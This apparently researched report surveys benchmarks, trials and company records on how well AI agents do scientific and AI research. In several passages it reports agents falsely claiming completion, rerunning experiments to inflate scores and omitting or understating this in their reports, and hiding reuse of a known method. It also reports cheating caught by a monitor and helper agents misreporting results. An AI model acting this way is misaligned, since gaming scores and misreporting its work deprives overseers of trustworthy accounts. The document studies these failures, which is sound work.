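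| 97 workflows | Complete a scientific workflow | The best combinations of model and harness finished 20 | Included ten models from different developers in the Claude Code harness, all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |

These results may be a poor guide to current systems, given how quickly scores rose on Terminal-Bench-Science. The most useful finding from the 97 workflows is that 641 of 849 failed runs in Claude Code (75.5%) still ended with a message that the work was complete.

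Suppose a system finishes 20 of the 97 workflows and reports completion for all 20, but also for 75.5% of the 77 it fails. It would report completion about 78 times, and about 58 of those reports would be false. A benchmark's test program detects these failures, but a scientist with a new problem has to write such a test or check the work by hand.

A benchmark paper may also test models that are much older than the paper itself. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six end-to-end systems the specifications of eight prize-winning machine learning papers. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or o3-mini, which were already old by then. Automatic reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 papers the systems wrote. Human experts reviewed those 10 and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. The experts knew that machines had written the papers, which may have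 made them stricter, but the result is consistent with the faults that other researchers found in The AI Scientist's work.

### The same tests with newer models

Running the same test on newer models gives better evidence of progress than comparing scores from different tests. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. In each competition, the agent trains a model and submits predictions, which a program scores against hidden answers. The agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one in the original competition.

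| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | 21% in 2024 | 78%, with a model from late 2025 |
| MLE-bench | 17% in October 2024 | 64% in February 2026 |

CORE-Bench's maintainers have declared it solved. MLE-bench's medals are only approximate, because the benchmark often uses new hidden tests made from the original training data. This limitation affects old and new scores alike, so it can't explain such a large rise, but better harnesses may explain part of the gain on either benchmark.

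In November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 98%, but on a later set of different problems. Models have clearly improved a great deal, but because the problems changed, the difference between the two scores doesn't measure by how much.

PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine learning papers from scratch, is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, the best agent scored 27% on part of the benchmark, where people scored 41%. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results.

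METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It estimates how long a set of software and research tasks would each take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours, though the model may take far less time.

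Time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months for recent models. At the faster rate, a five-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in a year. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its figures from June as not robust.

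To measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes nearly every task, METR can conclude only that its horizon is long. Harder tasks would solve this, but they are expensive to make, especially if people have to spend several days on each one to establish how long it takes.

### Eight attempts at a medal

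A single score also may not show how a model's failures are distributed. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts on MLE-bench, with 24 hours and one graphics processor for each attempt. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey of research benchmarks that the model won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions when it had eight attempts at each.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would fail all eight attempts at a competition with probability 0.831⁸, or about 0.23. It would then win at least one medal in about 77% of competitions, more than twice the actual figure. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain competitions.

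Both figures would result if the model had about an even chance of winning a medal in 34% of competitions and no chance in the rest. A single attempt would then succeed 0.34 × 0.5, or 17%, of the time. Eight attempts would almost always win a medal in the first group and never in the second, for a total of about 34%. The real pattern was surely less tidy, but there were probably many competitions in which the model could hardly ever win a medal, so making a hundred attempts instead of eight would have helped much less than the single-attempt score suggests.

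The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on whether someone can recognise the successful one. MLE-bench checks submissions against hidden answers, which a scientist usually doesn't have. A scientist who picked one of o1-preview's eight submissions at random would still have a 16.9% chance of getting one good enough for a medal. With a reliable test, they could keep the best one, as AlphaEvolve does with programs.

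### Good guesses without the data

DiscoveryBench is meant to test whether a system can make discoveries from data. It gives the system a dataset and a question, then scores the proposed hypothesis on whether it names the right variables, the right relationship between them and the conditions under which the relationship holds.

The benchmark also includes a control in which the system must answer without the data. The language model Llama-3 scored 11.5 without the data and 12.1 when it could write code to analyse them. It could therefore reach 95% of the higher score using only the question, the description of the dataset and what it already knew.

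A model asked how income relates to schooling can guess, without opening the data file, that income rises with schooling. The guess may be correct, but it would be the same whatever the file contained.

Llama-3 is an old model and both scores were low, so a current agent may gain much more from the data. The control is still worth repeating for each new model, because a more knowledgeable model can also guess better. Another approach would be to alter some of the data so that the obvious answer is wrong. For example, if income fell with schooling in the altered file but a system reported that it rose, the system would not have been using the data.

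### Choosing questions and finding unknown answers

Most benchmarks supply the research question, so they don't test the ability to choose a good one, which is a large part of research. Terminal-Bench-Science excludes tasks such as proposing hypotheses and reviewing literature, because every task must have an output that a program can check. Its developers also say they want to build a reliable assistant, not replace scientists in the creative parts of research.

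Benchmark developers remove tasks that turn out to be underspecified. This makes the test fairer, since an agent shouldn't fail because it couldn't guess what the task's author wanted. But scientists often start with a vague question, and much of their work is making it precise enough to test.

Some benchmarks, such as the scientific programming benchmark SciCode, use problems that experts have already divided into steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 26.0% of SciCode's steps but only 4.6% of its complete problems. Newer models would probably do much better on both, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could divide the problems into steps itself.

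Most benchmarks cannot include questions that nobody has answered, because the test program would have nothing to compare the result with. The exceptions are mostly in mathematics, where a program can check a new proof or a record-size cap set without a reference answer.

A simulation can bring a benchmark somewhat closer to laboratory research. The Vals Science Index, on which OpenAI also reports a record for GPT-6.2 Astra, includes tasks in which a model runs experiments to infer how a simulated system works. The model has to choose which experiments to run, and the builders can still grade its conclusion because they wrote the simulation. But real samples can be contaminated in ways that nobody thought to program into a simulation.

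## Controlled comparisons with human researchers

Comparing a machine with a researcher requires giving both the same problem and judging their work by the same standard. Several groups have tried this since 2024, and their results seem to contradict each other. Other trials compare people who use AI with people who don't.

### Research ideas before and after testing

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 language technology researchers. Some wrote one idea each on one of seven topics, and others rated ideas without knowing their source. The raters saw 49 proposals from people, 49 that a language model system generated and selected, and 49 that the system generated and a person selected. Before the rating, a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the wording would not reveal who or what wrote them.

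The raters gave the machine's ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, and saw no clear difference in feasibility. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the machine's ideas were the best of a large number it generated, while each person submitted only one, which favours the machine.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each received one at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing the source of the idea. Scores for the machine's ideas fell further than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and the human ideas ended up ahead on several.

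With only 43 projects, that final lead is uncertain, but the larger fall is clear. Readers can tell from a written proposal whether an idea is unusual, but they can tell much less about whether it will work. The ideas came from a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may do better. Testing them would take a lot of expert time, since the 43 projects took at least 4,300 hours.

### RE-Bench and the effect of time

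METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compared human experts and AI agents on seven automatically scored machine learning engineering tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high.

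Zhang and colleagues explain that the 32-hour human figure is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so nobody worked for the full 32 hours. Someone who did could build on what they had learned on the first day, so the figure may understate what people can do in that time. The agents' 32 hours also consisted of separate attempts.

These ratios are out of date because the agents ran on models that are two years old. But a short time limit can still favour an agent that works fast, and a long one can favour a person who learns along the way.

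### InnovationEval

An agent could do well in RE-Bench by applying known techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI that requires a new technique. The agent starts with a strong existing method and has to improve post-training, the further training that a language model receives after it has learned from a large body of text.

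People had already found a better method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was not in the training data of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model had internet access during the test. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 125 days.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Outcome |
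|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Tried SDPO, gave up after several poor experiments, and fell short of it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | The highest score, but still below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Given the paper | Still below SDPO |

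The two figures for Sol differ mainly because its method slowed training. If a method takes twice as long per step, it should be compared with a baseline that has trained for the same number of hours, not the same number of steps. Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope, which left 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

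Fable 5 and Sol also repeated nearly identical training runs until a lucky one scored higher. Their transcripts show they recognised that this would falsely inflate the scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also overstated how original their methods were, so a person had to check everything before the results were useful.

For the models that knew about SDPO, the experiment no longer tested invention. GPT-6 Astra, for example, searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method from a partial version of SDPO, without mentioning this in its report. These models still fell short, so having the right idea was not enough. How much this counts against them depends on how well a competent engineer with the paper would do under the same limits.

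Epoch's test is good evidence that these two models could not reliably produce an advance the size of SDPO, but weak evidence about how they compare with an average researcher. SDPO is a published success, and many researchers who set out to improve a strong method find nothing worth publishing, so the 15% figure does not mean that Sol is 15% as good as a researcher. The test also has only one hidden method so far.

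### Two questions from unpublished papers

InnovationEval told agents which numbers to improve, whereas *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a research question. Each question came from a paper submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so an agent could not look up the findings. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

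One question was about the personas that a language model can take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on each question, with $3,000 of model use and rented graphics processors.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. People had to fix one fault in the harness. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

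The agents did badly at deciding what to do next. The agent studying personas had planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours. After five hours it had some positive results from one and dropped the other two. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, although it had tested these approaches mostly on data it had altered artificially.

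Both agents had model reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, even over as many as 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of changing the study. David Africa, one of the authors who did the grading, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both runs ended with more than half of the model-use budget unspent.

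Graders may be too harsh if they know that a machine wrote a paper and have answered the same question in their own way. That is unlikely to explain these results, though, since both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review. The model reviewers' verdicts are weaker support because, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, reviewers that reject everything would have given the same verdicts.

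*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* comes from a team whose core members include people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they read the results. As a precaution, the team asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. According to the essay, the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs.

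GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model running in a different harness (OpenAI's Codex), repeated the study on tables and spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did better in finding a real dataset whose character had changed, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. These results cover only two research questions, which is a very small sample.

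### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports much better results obtained at Anthropic with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. An alignment failure is model behavior that goes against the developers' intentions, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's false belief. The study covered ten such failures, each measured by three to five benchmarks.

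For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would propose a training method, and a monitoring model would check the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

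(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to the worst result. With shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.064, or 0.4. If the score on any benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero. The scoring program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

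The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the original model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. Most of the gains held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the team implemented each one. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

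Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not run their ideas, see the scores and revise them. This put them at a serious disadvantage. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing the check on general abilities. A researcher who saw that an idea had damaged the model's mathematical ability could have tried again with gentler training, as the agents could.

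The agents also made many more attempts, with roughly 150 scored methods per failure compared with about four human ideas. If the agent methods were no better on average than the human ideas, and both varied equally, the best of the 154 or so would come from the agents about 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time. Their winning on all seven therefore shows that they could test many more ideas, not that their typical idea was better than a typical human one.

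Testing so many ideas was also cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of training time. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is a fairer test of the ideas because the same search process followed in both cases. Both groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the starting idea mattered little. However, the agents could abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try, and all of them had read the same survey of the literature. The result may not hold for problems where a search can't easily recover from a poor start.

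In an early study, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After the agent had worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The scores are close, but the agent had spent its time raising the model's score on this type of audit, while Anthropic's training also has to prevent problems the audit does not cover.

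### Why the same model can succeed and fail

The Anthropic agents and the rejected papers both relied on Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone can't explain the difference. The tasks supplied very different things:

| | Chen and colleagues | Owen and Bye | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Returned after every attempt | Supplied | None |
| Starting point | A small model and a survey of known remedies | A strong training method | A research question |
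| Limit | 48 hours, with half an hour of training per method | 3,000 GPU-hours | Six days and $3,000 of model use |
| Human standard | About four ideas per failure, which their authors could not test | One published method that worked | The standard of a leading conference |
| Result | Agents ahead on all seven failures | 15% of the human gain | Both papers rejected |

Poor judgement does less harm when methods are scored, because a program can pick out one good method among many weak ones. Without a score, the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves whether a hypothesis deserved a better experiment, and they kept deciding too early.

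InnovationEval also had a score, so a score alone is not enough. Its starting method was already strong, which left less to gain from known techniques, while Anthropic's agents had more room to use them. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one approach from the literature. ScientistTwo also had working code and a score, and it improved on most of the published methods it started from.

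The time each experiment takes determines how many guesses an agent can make. Testing roughly 150 methods at half an hour each takes about 75 GPU-hours of training per failure, far less than the 3,000 in InnovationEval, so total computing doesn't explain why Anthropic's agents did better. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of work, because each test of a remedy would take much longer.

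The harness may also explain some of the difference. Anthropic built its harness for this kind of search, while Kirgis and colleagues used a general one. In one test, removing the forum where agents shared results lowered the score for sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each version was run only once, so the drop could be chance.

Agents in Anthropic's study also looked for lucky scores, but a monitor caught them. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 in which an agent reran an unchanged method. In the shadow evaluations, where there was no score to inflate, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the main agents. Some helper agents misreported results, but the main agent caught all five cases.

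Newer models still fall short on at least one employer's ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own staff. A pass mark like this can hide progress because it doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a wide one.

### Software developers with and without AI

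Most scientists who use AI work alongside it, so it also matters whether AI makes people faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

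The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence, but only for a narrow situation. These developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an AI tool, and they mostly used models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A laboratory scientist who writes code once a month might have benefited even from those models.

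METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. For ten developers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on task time.

These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer leaves those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

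METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it could not tell from its data by how much, so it decided to change the study's design. Any similar trial in science will have the same measurement problem, because the people who gain most from a tool are often the least willing to give it up for half their work.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

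Language models are well suited to writing code, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of virology tasks. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet.

Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). A rough 95% interval for the models' effect on the completion rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6.

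The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit on such a difficult sequence. If the models had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The individual tasks give more information, because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five. In growing cells, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

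When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is consistent with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The participants used models from mid-2025. Newer ones may give better instructions, but a beginner still has to carry them out by hand.

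## Records of use in companies and surveys of scientists

Controlled trials take months, and newer models have often replaced the ones tested by the time the results appear. Companies that develop AI can follow current models more closely, because their own researchers use agents all day and the agents leave detailed records. OpenAI has published two reports based on such records: *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September, and a second report with the same main title on 18 November.

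### How often OpenAI's agents succeed alone

The main figures in the November report are estimates of how often agents complete a research task without a person stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to the September report, OpenAI judged success for its first figures, which covered January to July, by having an agent classify the outcome of each task. It counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could determine, and grouped them by an estimate of how long a person would need to do them.

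Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome and agents complete 46% of the other 60, or about 28, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

The classifier is also a model judge, so it may accept work that only looks finished. If it accepted one failure in ten and never rejected a success, a reported 23% would mean a true rate of 14%, and a reported 46% would mean 40%. The improvement would still be real. The trend would be misleading only if the error rate changed, for example because newer agents had become better at making unfinished work look complete.

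OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for human help, so the claim is compatible with agents failing about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks when they work alone. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

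### Which tasks researchers delegate

Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November findings. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

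Some evidence that doesn't rely on a model's grading supports the high rate on technical questions. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Requests also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. People would probably have kept asking their colleagues if the agents' answers were usually wrong.

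OpenAI warns that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code to run models, and their success rate at each stayed as shown in the table. Increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of their tasks would then raise their overall success rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

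The mix could also shift toward harder tasks as people come to trust their agents more, which would hide some of the improvement. The September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks by running the March and October agents on the same sample of old tasks.

### Real tasks and time horizons

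In October, agents completed slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves, so their 50% time horizon on this work was probably between two and three hours. In May, METR had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from this kind of gap that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work, because tasks that a program can score tend to be clear-cut.

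He is probably right that a 16-hour horizon does not mean an agent will finish half of the two-day tasks a researcher gives it. But the two figures measure different things, and they come from different companies' models. A researcher may step in because a quick correction saves time, and the task then no longer counts as an unassisted success, even if the agent would have finished it alone. A person given the same short request might also ask questions.

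Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. The October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than the March agents did on tasks half as long, so the length of task agents could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones.

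### More agents and more experiments

OpenAI's researchers have rapidly increased their use of agents. The table shows daily use per person at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above its own costs:

| 2026 | Median researcher | Researcher at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

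In October, agents ran each day for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, up from 0.5 in May. In August, researchers who ran experiments ran more of them than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had far more computing power by then.

OpenAI acknowledges that none of this measures progress. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Its own index of results, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's similar index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two indexes use different benchmarks, but the difference between the two rates, about 17%, is far smaller than the elevenfold increase in agents' working time.

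OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff how much they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's people and 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

These answers show that the staff value the agents highly. But the trade was hypothetical, and a team that actually lost 40% of its members for three months might answer differently. People can also badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

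### Who had the central ideas

OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) summarises their answers:

| Area of research | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training | All from people | Some developed in conversation with Codex |
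| Post-training | All from people | All from people |
| Safety monitoring | All from people | All from people |

One pre-training researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

People may remember their own contributions better than a machine's, and after a long conversation it can be hard to say where an idea began. A company that sells Codex may also have an incentive to report that Codex produces good ideas. The overall pattern is still believable because it matches the records, in which high-level planning makes up very little of what agents write. It also fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents did nearly all the engineering but chose poor directions.

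The researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One said they had no confidence that people would keep having better ideas than the agents for long.

### Anthropic's automation index

OpenAI's figures count completed tasks. Anthropic instead estimates how much of its AI research and development is done at each level of automation, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives the definitions and the results for August 2026:

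| Level | Role of the AI | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then solves it and puts the solution into use without people | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close direction | About 64% or more |
| AL0 to AL2 | From no part in the work to a smaller part than at AL3 | Less than 10% |

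The share that Claude led rose sharply, from below 1% in February to 26% six months later, but the size of this rise depends on the boundary between two neighbouring levels. If many tasks were already close to that boundary, they would all cross it if people directed the work somewhat less closely. The 26% figure also doesn't mean that people do 26% less work, because they still write the requests and supervise.

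Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A message such as "Claude is running the ablations" may look the same whether an engineer spent five minutes or half a day setting them up. Model judges tend to favour their own output, so Claude may also overrate its own contribution. Anthropic could check for this bias by having people grade a sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings.

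### Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of the company's research, fitting two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*.

Anthropic invited METR to examine that claim, and METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

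Part of the evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index included several models that Anthropic had not released. The system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models.

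METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that number. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, a large effect but less than a doubling. At the top of METR's range, where the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 3/1.4, or about 2.1.

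METR's central estimate therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's August finding, provided the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI caused. But METR thinks Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

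The evidence is weakest on what caused the change. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but the analysis compares one company before and after a date, with no similar company that went without AI. METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in other work.

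Readers can't settle this for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. An outside group that has seen the internal data is still a better source than the company alone.

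Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a 10 November filing in which the company said it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Because the filing is partly a forecast, it shouldn't count as a measurement that AI has doubled the pace.

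Anthropic had reasons both to overstate these figures and to understate them. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors. But reaching the threshold brings expectations of stronger security and monitoring, and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

### Large gains for individuals and smaller ones for the company

Anthropic's staff reported much larger productivity gains than the company's overall progress suggests. In informal Slack polls in October, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

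METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait as long for a training run to finish. Speed-ups measured on narrow tasks can be even larger, such as the roughly 52-fold speed-up that Anthropic's models achieved on its training-code task.

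Better surveys would be of limited help. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR also cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

### Code changes, releases and downloads

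Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic get the newest models first, can spend thousands of dollars a day on them and know them well. Ordinary firms are therefore a better guide to what AI does for most people who write software.

A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found output at 2.09 times the baseline. They measured output by counting the code changes that developers had merged or authored, as defined in the paper. This count is less prone to memory errors than estimates of time saved, but it treats a one-line correction and a new feature as equal. Measured output could double if developers only split their work into smaller changes. Developers may also take up AI just as a busy project begins, in which case some of the increase would have happened anyway.

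Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30% and downloads showed no matching increase. At the highest figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

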